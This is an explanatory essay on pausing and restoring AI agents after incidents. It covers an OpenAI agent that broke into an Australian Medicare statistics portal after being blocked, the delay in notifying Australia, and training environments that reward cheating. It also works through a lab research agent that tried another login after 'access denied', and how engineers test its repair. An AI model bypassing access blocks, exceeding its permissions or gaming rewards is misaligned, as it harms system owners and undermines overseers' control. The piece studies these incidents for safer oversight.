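In mid-August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's decision to slow down. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

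The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic stopped particular activities instead of all work on a model. The choice also fits Anthropic's known incidents, in which a faulty test had connected Claude to the real internet. Fortune reports that both companies also saw their reinforcement learning environments as part of the problem, since a model that earns rewards for cheating in training may learn to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has built a tool to alert staff to worrying activity.

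The evidence needed before work resumes depends on the fault. If a test machine could reach the internet during evaluations, engineers can check before every run that it no longer has a route there. If a training environment rewarded cheating, it is harder to show that the problem is fixed, because engineers have to look for ways to cheat and may not find them all. A new monitoring tool helps with both faults but doesn't show that either is gone.

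A narrow pause is less disruptive, so managers may be more willing to order one. But it works only if they have identified the cause correctly. OpenAI's staff had not done so when they rebuilt the software store in July.

### What late notice cost Australia

The organisation that owns an agent can stop it, but only the organisation whose system it broke into can fix the vulnerability it used. In June 2026, OpenAI gave an agent an internal test that involved researching public spending on medicines. When an Australian government website blocked its access to some information, the agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

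Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages released in parliament. The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Nobody had identified the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | OpenAI, then security staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |

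The first period ended on 12 August at the latest, because OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by then. The team had been searching billions of past runs for misconduct. It emailed Australia on 10 September, at an address the public uses to report security flaws. Services Australia's staff found the message about 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

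The data was not very sensitive. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patient records, and ministers called the impact relatively minor. The greater danger was that anyone else could have used the flaw during the 29 days when OpenAI knew about it and the portal's owner did not. The government also had to work out what had happened three months earlier. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew until OpenAI gave it a technical briefing on 22 September.

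Late notice also left officials with little control over how the public learned of the breach. Government staff worried that OpenAI might announce it first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The Australian government was also slow to share the news internally, and the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

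According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification validating and investigating the facts. Services Australia did not need a full investigation to start protecting the portal, though some checking is necessary to avoid wasting people's time with false warnings. OpenAI could have sent a short warning with the affected system's address and a description of the flaw, then supplied the rest later. It should also have telephoned someone. The Cruise suspension similarly showed why a company should not leave an authority to learn the most important fact from somebody else.

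OpenAI has since set deadlines for public reports, according to press coverage that an Australian official cited. It would report incidents that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Under the longer deadline, counted from 12 August, Australia would have received the warning by 28 August, almost two weeks sooner than it did. The deadline for telling victims should be shorter than the one for telling the public, because victims can use the time to repair the flaw.

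### The price of stopping

OpenAI reported that pausing brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public when they disagreed over whether to slow down. A pause can also delay safety research that needs the same models. OpenAI reduced this delay by moving safety work to the secure systems first and, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), by shifting resources towards safety during the pause. Safeguards that stay on afterwards continue to use computing power.

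The harm from continuing is harder to estimate, and much of it falls on outsiders. OpenAI bears the loss when its training stops, but Hugging Face and Services Australia had to deal with intrusions by agents they never agreed to host. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore restart too early. Legal liability can partly correct this, and Australia's inquiry is considering whether OpenAI committed an offence.

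Someone who has to decide quickly can make a rough comparison. Let *q* be the chance that an alert is real, *H* the harm if it is real and the agent continues, and *C* the cost of pausing. Stopping is worthwhile if

*qH* > *C*.

Suppose a sensor suggests that the laboratory robot is overheating a sample. Stopping the robot for a day wastes $400 of the technician's time, while a fire could cost $200,000, so the chemist should stop it if the chance of a fire is above 0.2%. If she suspects only that the agent is ordering the wrong gloves, the clerk could take over the 14 ordinary orders for about $105. The card holds $500, so stopping the agent is worthwhile if the chance of losing the full amount is above 21%.

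The attempt to use another login has no such limit, because the agent could reach anything that login gives access to. The chemist is right to stop all four activities, even though the attempt failed.

### Restoring the research agent's access

Engineers first establish that the database had returned only "access denied", and that the agent had come across the old script while looking for test records. They then remove the login, search for others and change the message to include an instruction to stop and ask the chemist.

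The engineers then replay the episode from a saved copy of the session. With the old message, the agent tries the other login in 12 of 60 runs. With the new message, it does so in none of 60, which puts the upper bound on the rate in this situation at about 5%. The replays must include a decoy login, because without one a clean result would show only that the agent had nothing to misuse.

Next, an engineer who has no stake in the coating project writes 300 different tests. In each, the agent is refused something and has a tempting way around the refusal. The agent's developers and the people who made the repair don't see the tests beforehand. If the agent passes all 300 without recognising them as tests, the bound falls to 1%.

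The chemist then restores the agent's read access to the coating's test records for two days, while an engineer reviews every refusal in the log. The clerk places all orders during that time, and the robot stays off. If the agent respects the refusals, the chemist can restore its access to the card and the simulations, then the robot. If it looks for another login in any test, she keeps its access closed and gives the remaining work to a person or a different model.
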